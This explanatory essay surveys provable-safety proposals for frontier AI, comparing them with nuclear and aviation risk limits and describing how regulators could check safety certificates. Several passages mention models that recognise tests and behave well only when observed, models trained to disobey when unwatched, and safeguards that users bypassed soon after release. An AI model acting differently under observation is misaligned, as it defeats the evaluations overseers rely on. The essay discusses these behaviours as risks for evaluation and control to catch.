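# Provable safety in government safety institutes and regulatory proposals

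## What a safety guarantee is, and who has asked for one

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a mathematical result: either a proof that the system cannot cause a specific harm or, more weakly, an upper limit on the harm's probability, derived from stated assumptions. Nuclear and aviation regulators already use numerical limits on risk. Some AI researchers want governments to regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) in a similar way, letting developers run such a system only after they produce a guarantee. Nobody can yet produce one for a frontier system, so a law requiring it today would in effect ban these systems until research made a guarantee possible.

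Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave the approach its name and standard description in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The 17 authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. These three and the lead author, David Dalrymple, say that at the British government's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, they realised how similar their separate research plans were. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that above some threshold of risk or capability the burden of proof should fall on the developer, and that tests alone cannot meet it.

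Six bodies and documents come up repeatedly in the debate:

- The UK AI Security Institute, known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, is the British government's research body for risks from advanced AI.
- ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British public funder of ambitious research and pays for a programme on mathematical assurance called Safeguarded AI.
- The Future of Life Institute is an American non-profit, co-founded by Tegmark, that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies and above all of AI.
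- The International Dialogues on AI Safety are meetings, begun in 2023, at which Chinese and Western scientists agree joint statements on AI risk.
- The International AI Safety Report is a review of the scientific evidence that grew out of the Bletchley summit, with Bengio as its chair.
- The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities that scientists drew up around conferences in Singapore in 2025 and 2026.

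The last two do not call for any legal requirements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes no policy recommendations, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presents a consensus on research rather than policy.

### The three parts, in a water tank

Guaranteed safe AI has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states precisely which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification within the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

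Suppose the water in a tank must stay below 100 centimetres. Once a minute, a controller reads a gauge and opens the inlet valve for the next minute only if the reading is below 95.

The world model here consists of three claims. An open valve raises the level by at most 3 centimetres in a minute, a shut valve never lets it rise, and the gauge is wrong by at most 1 centimetre. The specification is that the level is always below 100. The verifier's proof has two cases. If the gauge reads under 95, the true level is under 96, and a minute with the valve open leaves it under 99. If the gauge reads 95 or more, the valve stays shut and the level cannot rise. A tank that starts under 99 therefore stays under 99 for as long as the controller runs.

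The statement "the level is under 99" is a small example of a certificate, a mathematical object that may be hard to find but is easy to check and that, if valid, implies the safety property. Finding a certificate for a complicated system can take a long time. Ammann proposes in *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's 2026 account of its programme, to leave that search to AI and keep the checker small and trusted.

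Dalrymple and colleagues also give the definition in symbols. A policy π is the system's rule for choosing actions, and m is the world model. The specification is a function ψ(π, m) with values between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the tank never overflows. The verifier V computes or estimates that value, and the system qualifies if the result lies in "some permissible set". The definition does not specify that set. How much risk is acceptable is a political choice that someone must make before the mathematics can start.

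The proof applies to the real tank only if the three claims about the tank are true. If the valve jams open, the water overflows even though the proof is still mathematically correct. Dalrymple and colleagues account for this with a simple bound. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a property proved within the model holds in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the valve has a one-in-a-million chance of jamming in any given minute. The probability that the model fails is about 0.14% over a day and about 41% over a year of 525,600 minutes. To get the yearly figure down to one in a thousand, the chance of a jam would have to be about two in a billion per minute, and evidence about valves would have to support that number.

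"Safe" is much harder to define for a chatbot that should never give harmful advice than for a tank, where it is a single measurement. Whether advice does harm depends on who receives it and what happens afterwards, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could use a measurable proxy for harm, but a capable system that optimises against the proxy may satisfy it and still do harm.

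A second objection is that the world is too complex for any adequate model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate prediction is possible. The first answer is stronger, because an AI system's ability to predict people does not give an inspector a readable model. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability where human behaviour is involved.

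### Guarantees weaker than a proof

The 2024 paper does not insist on full proof. It also accepts a sound upper bound on the probability of harm and, where neither is available, an estimate of such a bound that converges with more computation. Its authors grade verifiers from 0 to 10:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–2 | Improvised tests (1) or a standard set of tests that allows comparison between systems (2) |
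| 3–5 | Randomised tests (3), or an automated search for failures from outside the system (4) or with a view of its internal states (5) |
| 6–7 | A search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever, with the likeliest trouble spots first at Level 7 |
| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which is zero in the case of a formal proof |
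| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They count only Levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. The step from Level 7 to Level 8 would matter to a regulator with a deadline, because a search that will eventually cover everything gives no measure of what it has missed by then.

The other two components also have scales. The scale for world models starts with no model. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect, Level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and Level 4 is a model proved consistent with the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification holds in every possible world. On the scale for specifications, Level 1 is the intuitions of human judges, and Level 2 is a rule in ordinary language that another AI system interprets. Level 3 is a hand-written formal rule for one narrow property, and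 Level 7, the highest, is a complete encoding of everything humans want.

The tank has a Level 3 specification and a Level 10 verifier. A developer could also pair a Level 10 verifier with a Level 1 world model and get a flawless proof about a simulator that nobody understands. A rule that requires "a proof" but sets no standard for the specification or the world model would allow this.

### Whole systems, components and code

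A neural network might replace the tank's simple rule because it predicts demand and saves energy. Proving anything useful about the network may be very difficult. Engineers can instead put a small program between the network and the valve that blocks any opening while the gauge reads 95 or more. The two-case proof then applies to the small program, whatever the network outputs. ARIA's original plan used the same idea on a larger scale, with a verified "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI system and the world. A gatekeeper protects only against actions it can block, so if the network can also change the pressure in the pipes, the proof about the valve does not cover the pipes.

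Engineers can also verify what an AI system produces. One example in the 2024 paper is translating software from one programming language to another, with a proof that the new program behaves like the old one and lacks certain kinds of security hole. Such a proof is evidence only about the program, not about how the model that wrote it will behave in its next task.

Much confusion about "provably safe AI" comes from failing to distinguish proofs about an AI system's behaviour from proofs about the code it writes or the software around it. Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, list AI-written code, scaffolding (the software around a model) and containment measures as things that formal verification could cover, and state that current methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems. Casper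 and Mindermann repeated that judgement in 2026. Ammann now aims ARIA's programme at things AI produces, such as code, chip designs and control systems. She also observes that as AI takes over the work of proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to understand and audit.

### The range of evidence a rule could demand

The least a rule could require is a published policy. Many leading developers have a safety framework, a document that sets out which risks they promise to watch for, how they will measure them and what they will do in response. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues explain in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that a framework sets principles across the organisation, and the developer still needs to show that a particular system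 meets them.

Testing provides evidence about an actual system and can expose dangerous behaviour for the developer to correct, but it cannot show that none remains. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. They also consider a self-driving car that drives a million miles without a failure. One may conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. However, a car with exactly that failure rate would still have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure, and ruling the rate out with 95% confidence takes about three million failure-free miles. The calculation also assumes that later driving resembles the test. This kind of assumption has become harder to defend for AI models, as Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish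 tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

Following a Ministry of Defence standard, UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, recommend the method partly because aviation and nuclear power already use it. The evidence can be of any kind, including a few benchmark scores, a hired team's failure to break the safeguards, or a formal proof, so some safety cases are much stronger than others. The method's main contribution is to lay out the reasoning so that a critic can challenge a particular step.

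Safety cases for frontier AI are still immature. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK institute wrote in early 2025 that nobody yet knew how to write a full and correct one, and that even the wording of the top-level claim was an open problem. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises how AI researchers and developers have understood the method, and draws on the older field of safety assurance to correct that understanding.

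A numerical bound puts an upper figure on the remaining risk, which a government can compare with a limit, such as a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size. An estimate, such as a 1% chance of disaster, can rest on expert opinion alone, but a bound needs a derivation that others can follow. For example, if two detectors each miss a danger at most once in a thousand times, and their failures are independent, both miss it at most once in a million. If they learned from the same data and share the same blind spots, both could miss it as often as once in a thousand times. Any dispute over the bound would be about whether the failures are independent.

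Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking each step, that a system meets a precise specification under stated assumptions. Tegmark and colleagues call it a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions". Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, notes that formal verification scales poorly and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, which usually have no mathematical form. For example, it can handle a rule like "never exceed the speed limit" but mostly cannot handle one like "never mislead a patient".

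This ordering from policy to proof is rough. For example, a developer could prove that a chatbot's replies never exceed a thousand words, but that proof would be less useful to the public than a week of competent testing.

### What must be shown, to what standard, and who judges

Any proposed rule raises three separate questions: what the developer must show, to what standard, and who judges. A water authority could require only that the tank never overflows, or also that the water stays drinkable. It could accept a year without an accident, a bound of one overflow in 10,000 years, or a proof. The judge could be the company's own engineer, a hired auditor or a government inspector. A strict answer to one question does not make up for a lax answer to another. For example, a formal proof that only the company has seen may reassure the public less than modest tests run by an inspector.

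It is not settled who should judge safety claims about frontier AI. Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe a procedure in which the writer of a safety case sends it to a team of critics and then to a decision-maker. For now, they expect safety cases to be most useful for decisions inside a company. Dalrymple and colleagues propose setting the limits on risk through collective deliberation. The developer would state every assumption behind its guarantee, and a regulator could challenge any of them. Even if the proof were flawless, the regulator would still have to decide whether the assumptions are true and whether the proof concerns the right harm.

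## Numerical risk limits in other industries and their transfer to AI

Advocates of mandatory safety guarantees often cite nuclear reactors and airliners as precedents. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) draws on nuclear safety in particular and proposes that AI developers show regulators that certain risks stay below set limits. AI so far has little of what accompanies such limits in the older industries: a model of how failures happen, data on how often components fail, and a regulator who reviews the analysis.

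### Reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued its safety goals in 1986, prompted by the Three Mile Island accident. It defined acceptable risk by comparison with risks people already face. For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. A parallel goal covers cancer. Deaths are hard to predict because they depend on things like the wind, so the NRC also uses a simpler benchmark, which is that core damage should occur less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.

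Wasil and colleagues describe this benchmark as something reactor designs "must show", but NRC documents give it a weaker status. In *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, Travers (2000) calls it a "subsidiary" objective and writes that the safety goals "are not limits, but something to strive to attain". The commission had also told its staff not to base specific licensing decisions on the goals.

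A core damage frequency of once in 10,000 years is too low to check by watching one reactor, so analysts calculate it in steps that the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* sets out. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken cooling pipe, and estimate how often each occurs. They then use an event tree to trace the plant's response through its safety systems, and a fault tree to derive each system's chance of failing from the failure rates of its parts. Finally, they multiply the probabilities along each path to core damage and add up the paths to get the total frequency.

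The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, describes a reactor that loses its normal supply of cooling water and has five other systems that could replace it. Their chances of failing are 95%, 26%, 12%, 32% and 28%, so all five fail about 0.27% of the time. If the normal supply failed once in 100 years, these failures alone would damage the core about 2.7 times in 100,000 years, roughly a quarter of what the benchmark allows.

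Probabilistic risk assessment works because pumps and valves, unlike reactor cores, fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) reports that operating records for selected components broadly agree with the failure rates in earlier plant models.

The totals are harder to confirm. Recent estimates for American plants average about 5 core damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years. After the 2011 Fukushima accidents, critics objected that such estimates were far below the historical accident rate and that no assessment had predicted what happened at Fukushima. America's one core damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years suggests a rate at least five times the plant average. In a report for the NRC, Siu and colleagues reply that dividing accidents by years treats all reactors as identical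 and ignores the improvements that followed each accident. They are right, and a single accident is also too little evidence to settle whether the estimates are too low. By their calculation, it is compatible with any rate from about 1 to 80 per 100,000 reactor-years, which includes the plant average. They put the uncertainty in the calculated estimates at "orders of magnitude".

Plant owners do most of these calculations. The Union of Concerned Scientists once complained that the NRC set no minimum standards for the calculations and that the results were too optimistic, partly because they ignored spent fuel. The NRC has since endorsed technical standards and a peer-review process, and it keeps its own risk models of the plants. It also considers every calculation alongside safety margins, layers of backup protection and compliance with ordinary engineering rules.

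### Aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that any failure likely to kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines this as a probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour.

The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that system failures should cause a severe accident less than once in ten million flight hours. Checking every hazard against a shared total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or once in a billion flight hours. The limit therefore applies to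 each failure condition separately, and the FAA says its values are not goals for the accident rate.

Approval requires more than meeting the numerical limit. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable, and the FAA gives little weight to a calculation if experience shows that the failure happens. The FAA concedes that component data are rarely precise, and may accept a result within a factor of three of the limit. The manufacturer must justify its data and assumptions, and add a margin where it cannot validate them. The FAA currently considers numerical estimates of crew error unfeasible. This limitation matters for AI because many of the feared harms depend on what people do with a system.

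The FAA treats complex electronics and software differently. It notes that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible because nobody can determine all its states. Instead, it accepts "development assurance", a disciplined process of writing requirements, checking that they are complete and verifying the design against them. The process is stricter where a failure would be worse. The FAA therefore relies largely on evidence about how engineers built these systems, which are the part of an aircraft that most resembles an AI system.

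### Where regulators accept formal proof

Formal proof can form part of that evidence. The main industry standard for airborne software, DO-178C, has a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises both, but does not let applicants use the supplement on its own. A manufacturer can offer a proof for some of the standard's objectives but must still meet the rest. According to Joyce's *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), such a proof must be "at least as good as" the conventional approach.

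In *DO-333 Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller tried three techniques on a two-channel flight guidance system for a NASA project. They used theorem proving, in which an engineer and a computer construct a proof together; model checking, in which a computer searches a model's possible states for a violation; and abstract interpretation, which analyses a program using approximate values that cover all the real ones. The study shows what evidence each technique could give a certifier, but does not carry out a complete certification.

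The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. At the highest of its seven assurance levels, the developer must supply a formal model of the product's security policy and a formal account of its design. Evaluators still test the product and look for weaknesses.

Both schemes suit programs that people write to meet requirements fixed in advance. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, and nobody has a full written requirement for tasks such as recognising a runway. *Science of Safe AI* describes learned vision systems and controllers as difficult to verify formally, and calls for new ways to certify aircraft whose autopilots steer by camera.

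### How many tests a small probability takes

The self-driving car's three million failure-free miles follow from a general rule. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the true probability is below p needs this chance to be under 5%. That takes about 3/p trials without a failure, because e⁻³ is just under 0.05.

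For a failure probability of one in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000 trials. Testing for the aviation figure of one in a billion per hour would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would need 340 years. A single failure during testing would increase the required hours by more than half.

Engineers avoid this by testing redundant parts separately. Suppose an aircraft has two independent channels and can fly safely on either. If each fails less than once in 32,000 hours, both fail in the same hour less than once in a billion hours. Confirming the rate for one channel takes about 96,000 hours of testing, which a hundred test rigs could complete in 40 days. This calculation holds only if the channels fail independently, so the FAA expects manufacturers to look for common causes, such as a fire or a shared design error, that could disable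 both.

Frontier AI systems cannot yet be divided up in this way. A large neural network has no equivalent of pumps and valves with known failure rates, and two models trained on similar data may share the same faults. This leaves testing the whole system, which is feasible for some failures. For example, a developer can automatically run 300,000 conversations with a chatbot. But a service with 100 million conversations a day could meet a limit of one failure in 100,000 and still fail 1,000 times a day. Developers also cannot safely run trials for events such as losing control of a powerful system.

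Proof is therefore appealing, because a valid proof covers every case within its assumptions, including cases no tester would think of, without sampling.

The 3/p rule also assumes that tests resemble real use. Attackers already make this assumption less accurate, because they search for the rare input that works instead of drawing one at random. A model that recognises tests violates it completely. Suppose a model detects 99% of tests and behaves well whenever it does. Of 300,000 clean results, only 3,000 are then evidence of how it behaves in use, so the tester can claim a failure rate below one in 1,000, not one in 100,000. In practice the tester does not know what share of tests the model detected, so they cannot claim any failure rate, even after running more tests of the same kind.

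### The "affirmative safety" proposal

Under the proposal in *Affirmative safety*, a regulator would name categories of risk and set an acceptable level for each, and the developer would have to show that its activities stay below it. The absence of evidence of danger would not be enough. Wasil and colleagues offer these thresholds as illustrations:

| Example threshold | Risks |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | AI-enabled biological weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; other major threats to national security; widespread loss of control over AI |
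| 1 in 10,000 | Increased bias and discrimination; misinformation |
| 1 in 1,000 | Unprecedented concentration of power; economic shock |

None of the thresholds has a period or unit of exposure, so a limit of 1 in 100,000 could apply to a year, a model's lifetime or everything a company ever does. If it applies to each developer each year, ten developers could together create a risk of about 1 in 1,000 over a decade. If it applies to each day, one developer could create a risk of 1 in 274 in a year. The nuclear and aviation figures avoid this ambiguity because they are rates of core damage per reactor-year and failures per flight hour. Wasil and colleagues' summary of the nuclear goals has a related problem. Its main text gives a limit of 0.1% on the risk of fatalities, and only a footnote explains that this means 0.1% of certain other risks.

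They describe three kinds of technical evidence. One is behavioural evidence, which concerns a model's outputs and comes from evaluations, attempts to provoke dangerous answers, and "sandwiching" experiments. In these experiments, a novice helps train a model on a task, and an expert then checks whether the model learned the task or only how to satisfy the novice.

Cognitive evidence concerns what happens inside the model. In one proposed test, a developer receives models that give identical outputs and must examine their internal workings to identify which ones were trained to disobey when they infer that nobody is watching. This would avoid the problem of models that behave well under observation, but small trials could not support the proposed thresholds. By the 3/p rule, a perfect score on 100 models shows only that the method's error rate is below about 3%.

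Developmental evidence concerns how the developer built the system, and it can include formal verification. Wasil and colleagues suggest that regulators could require formal verification that a powerful system will behave safely within provable bounds on its capabilities. Proofs could cover the training process, the hardware or the code. If researchers found an approach to AI with such guarantees built in, governments might have to make it compulsory above some level of capability, because it would probably cost more than ordinary methods. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that few such guarantees exist yet.

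The developer would also have to show good information security, a sound safety culture and emergency plans. The paper does not explain how to combine all this evidence into a probability that a regulator could compare with 1 in 100,000. Reactor analysts calculate such a probability using event trees and component data.

### Attempts to put numbers on AI risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung agree in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that limits on risk are more principled than limits on capability, such as a rule that applies once a model can help a novice make a weapon. But they find risk much harder to assess reliably. They advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and for now to base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to define their own risk tiers.

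Narayanan and Kapoor make a more basic objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). A forecaster can derive a probability from similar past events or from a well-tested theory, but neither exists for human extinction caused by AI. The published figures are therefore personal judgements, and they vary enormously. The objection applies equally to the "Compton constant", a proposed estimate of the chance that humanity loses control of advanced AI.

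One response is to start with harms that leave more data. SaferAI, the organisation of an *Affirmative safety* co-author, did this for cybercrime in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Its researchers modelled nine kinds of attack and broke each into steps. Human experts, and language models simulating experts, then estimated how an AI system with a given benchmark score would change the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage. A simulation combined these estimates into a range. The method is structured like a reactor assessment, but it relies on judgement in many places where a reactor analyst would use failure records.

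The nuclear record also suggests that a rough risk estimate can still guide decisions. Siu and colleagues point out that the change in risk from modifying a plant is less sensitive to many of the uncertainties than the total risk is, because the same model produces both the before and after figures. Risk assessments showed how dangerous a complete loss of alternating-current power could be, which led the NRC in 1988 to require plants to withstand one. Similarly, an AI risk estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten might still show which of two safeguards reduces risk more.

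This argument supports using estimates to compare options, but testing them against a fixed limit requires more precision. If a developer estimates a risk of 1 in 100,000 and could be wrong by a factor of ten, the true risk could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000. A regulator who followed the FAA's practice of treating uncertainty conservatively would compare the upper end of that range with the limit. To meet a limit of 1 in 100,000, the developer would then need a central estimate of 1 in 1,000,000, or better evidence to narrow the range.

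## How a regulator could check a proof of safety

A regulator who wants a derived bound on risk, not just an estimate, must be able to check the derivation. The regulator would first agree on the specification and then on the world model, receive the certificate, check it, confirm that it applies to the system in use, monitor whether the world still fits the model, and repeat the process after each update.

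Suppose a grid operator wants an AI controller to keep the grid's frequency within limits. The frequency, nominally 60 hertz in the United States, rises when generators supply more power than customers use and falls when they supply less. Supply and demand never match exactly, so the controller has to keep correcting the difference, for example by charging and discharging large batteries.

### Agreeing on the specification and the world model

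The specification could require the grid's frequency to stay between 59.5 and 60.5 hertz, with at most a one-in-a-million chance of failure in a year. The regulator has to choose the range, the probability and the period. The power-grid example in *Safety-Critical Control Synthesis for network systems with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) uses a much narrower range, about 0.008 hertz either side of 60. A narrower range is safer, but a proof is impossible if no controller could keep the frequency within that range through a large disturbance.

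Even this simple specification has a gap. A controller could hold the frequency steady by cutting off a city whenever demand rose. The regulator would need a rule about disconnecting customers, and somebody would have to think of it in advance, because the verifier checks only what is in the specification.

The world model describes how fast the frequency moves when supply and demand differ, how quickly the batteries respond, and how inaccurate the meters can be. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) explains that a model must be sound but need not be exact. Here, that means the model must allow for everything the real grid might do, but does not have to predict demand. It could, for example, allow any change in demand of up to 300 megawatts in a second, and the proof would have to cover the worst case. Generous allowances make the model easier to defend but the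 proof harder to find. The regulator's engineers can compare the allowances with records of past disturbances, although the next disturbance may be of a new kind.

### The certificate

The developer then hands over the controller with a certificate. One suitable kind is a function V that assigns a number to every state of the grid. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, set out conditions for such a function. For safety alone and a limit of one in a million, they are:

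1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 in every permitted starting state.
3. V is at least 1,000,000 in every unsafe state.
4. From any state where V is below 1,000,000, the expected value of V one step later is no higher than its current value.

Mathematicians call a quantity that does not rise in expectation a supermartingale. If V meets all four conditions, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most one in a million.

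This is because V behaves like a gambler's money in a casino where no game favours the player. The gambler starts with at most $1, cannot go into debt, and stops playing on reaching $1,000,000. If the chance of getting there were more than one in a million, the gambler would end up with more than $1 on average, which is impossible when no game raises the average. In general, the chance that V ever reaches a level λ is at most V(start)/λ.

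Within the model, a V that meets all four conditions exists whenever the claim is true, because a million times the chance of failure from each state meets them. Computing that chance exactly is usually infeasible, so developers look for a simpler function that is never less than a million times the chance. If a large enough disturbance could strike on any day, the grid will eventually fail, so no V can cover unlimited time. Developers can then let V also depend on the time left in the year, and the same argument bounds the risk for that year.

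Žikelić and colleagues search for V with two programs. The first trains two neural networks, one as the controller and one as V. The second looks for states that break a condition and sends them back as training examples. On three small test problems, such as balancing a pendulum, the best certificates guaranteed success with a probability of 90% to 93%, so the risk of failure was at most 7% to 10%. That limit is far above one in a million.

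A second experiment started with poorly trained controllers. The method found no certificate for any of the three problems when the controllers were fixed, but it found one for two of them when it could also adjust the controller. A regulator therefore cannot assume that a developer can obtain a proof for a finished product. The developer may have to design the controller to be provable from the start. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) also describes learning the controller and the certificate together.

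### Checking it

The fourth condition has to hold in infinitely many states, so the checking program divides them into small cells and tests the corners of each against a slightly stricter condition. The extra strictness ensures that the original condition also holds between the corners, because V and the controller's output can change by at most a known amount over a short distance.

With 100 divisions per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells, but 20 variables give 10⁴⁰, far too many to check. Power-grid researchers therefore exploit the structure of the problem. Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, use a built-in formula to restrict a neural controller to safe actions. On a small test network with nine junctions, this controller had a lower operating cost than a conventional one with the same guarantee. *Distributed Transient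 Frequency Control for Power Networks with Stability and Performance Guarantees* (2018) presents a non-neural controller for a 39-junction network and analyses the effects of faulty measurements and uncertain parameters. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) continues the research on neural controllers.

If the complicated software that searches the cells also writes out a formal proof, the regulator can check the proof instead of trusting the software. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to do this. A regulator could write its own checker, or commission two from different teams.

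The proof must also describe the controller accurately. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, warns that because computers round numbers, a proof that treats them as exact can be irrelevant to the real network. Similarly, *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2024) shows that a model that moves through time in steps can behave differently from the continuous system it represents. In one of the paper's examples, disturbances die away at a rate of 0.69 in the stepwise model and 0.5 in the continuous one. A proof about steps would also miss a frequency that crossed the limit between two steps.

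### Matching the proof to the machine

After the checker confirms a statement about a file, the regulator still needs to know that the computer in the control room runs that file. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that this is a serious weakness. The owner of a machine cannot easily tell whether its circuits match those in the proof, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet has no way of knowing what system is responding. Dickson concludes that proofs about physical systems would need intensive and continuous inspection.

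Ammann replies that cryptography can tie a proof to a system. For example, the developer could compute a digital fingerprint of the controller's file, which changes if anyone alters the file, and include it in the proof. A secure chip in the control room would then report the digitally signed fingerprint of the program it is running. The regulator would have to trust the chip and its connections to the batteries, so Dickson is right that some inspection remains. But inspecting one type of chip is much less work than examining every machine down to its transistors. Ammann's 2026 account of ARIA's programme still lists the problem as open.

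Parties who distrust each other, such as a foreign manufacturer and a national regulator, can share a proof of safety because each can run its own checker. They only have to agree on the specification and the world model.

Checking is harder if the developer wants to keep the controller a trade secret. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer could convince the regulator that it has a controller with a given fingerprint, and a V that meets the four conditions for the agreed specification and model, without revealing anything else about either. Another option is confidential computing, in which a sealed part of a processor runs the checker on the secret files and signs the result. Both sides then have to trust the processor's manufacturer. Ammann says that both methods need more work before they suit proofs of this size and kind.

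With either method, the regulator should be able to see the specification and the world model, because no checker can detect a wrong assumption. If a detailed model of the grid would help saboteurs, an inspector with security clearance could review it.

### When the world model is wrong

Suppose V proves a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model is wrong. If it is wrong, the proof gives no protection, so a cautious regulator counts that whole 1% as possible failure. The bound on total risk is then

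1% + 99% × 0.0001% ≈ 1.0001%.

If the developer found a V that proved a risk of one in a billion, the total would fall only to about 1.0000001%. Halving the chance of model error would halve the total. The regulator should therefore put almost all of its effort into the model. The 1% chance of model error is a judgement that no certificate can supply.

Monitoring can reduce this risk. A program compares the grid's measurements with what the model allows and hands control to a simpler backup controller if they disagree. Nobody can switch off a grid's controller without a replacement, so the backup needs its own proof. Ammann describes a design that makes the main controller easier to approve, because the proof has to show only that the backup could still bring the grid to safety from any state the main controller might put it in within the next two steps. If the backup could not do so, it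 takes over immediately.

Commenting on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea, but one that would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. However, the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor tests whether it is. The comment is still a fair warning against quoting the one-in-a-million figure as the risk to the public.

### After an update

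A change in the controller or the grid can invalidate the certificate. Producing a new one takes a lot of computing, but *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) describes a way to keep part of the guarantee if the change affects only a known set of states. In one example, a warehouse robot had at least an 88% chance of getting safely from one room to another. After an obstacle appeared in a room off its route, the old certificate could still be used to guarantee a 70% chance. Across the paper's experiments, this recalculation took about a thousandth of the computing needed for a new certificate.

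The same reasoning applies to the grid. Suppose new equipment makes the model unreliable whenever the frequency is below 59.7 hertz, and V is at least 1,000 in all those states. The grid has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever entering them. Even if it always failed after entering them, the bound on the chance of failure would rise only from one in a million to one in a thousand. If V is 1 or less anywhere in the affected region, the proof no longer gives a useful guarantee. Retraining a neural controller usually changes its behaviour everywhere, so this shortcut would rarely help with a new version of the software.

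### Harms that resist specification

A general-purpose chat assistant would fail at the first step, because nobody can write a full specification of what it must not do or a model of everyone who might read its answers. Dickson uses misinformation as an example. A reader might post an answer on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so it is unclear whose minds the model would have to include. True statements and real photographs can also mislead when taken out of context.

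The assistant's size is another obstacle. The neural networks in control systems are usually much smaller than language models, and Hatfield-Dodds says that even a language model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can handle. Monitoring would not make up for this, because an assistant has no equivalent of the frequency meter. As *Science of Safe AI* points out, a monitor often has no correct answer to compare with a system's behaviour.

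Ammann largely accepts this. She thinks guaranteed safe AI is poorly suited to chatbots but suits electrical grids and supply chains, which scientists understand well and which do not behave chaotically. She also says the approach seeks guarantees relative to a formal world model, not guarantees about the inner workings of a large AI model.

### Effects outside the model

Dickson's broader objection is that proofs are about symbols, and no set of symbols fully describes the world where harm happens. For example, engineers used formal verification to rule out internal faults in the landing software of NASA's Perseverance rover, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. In one analysis he cites, software faults account for about 20% of the risk to Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

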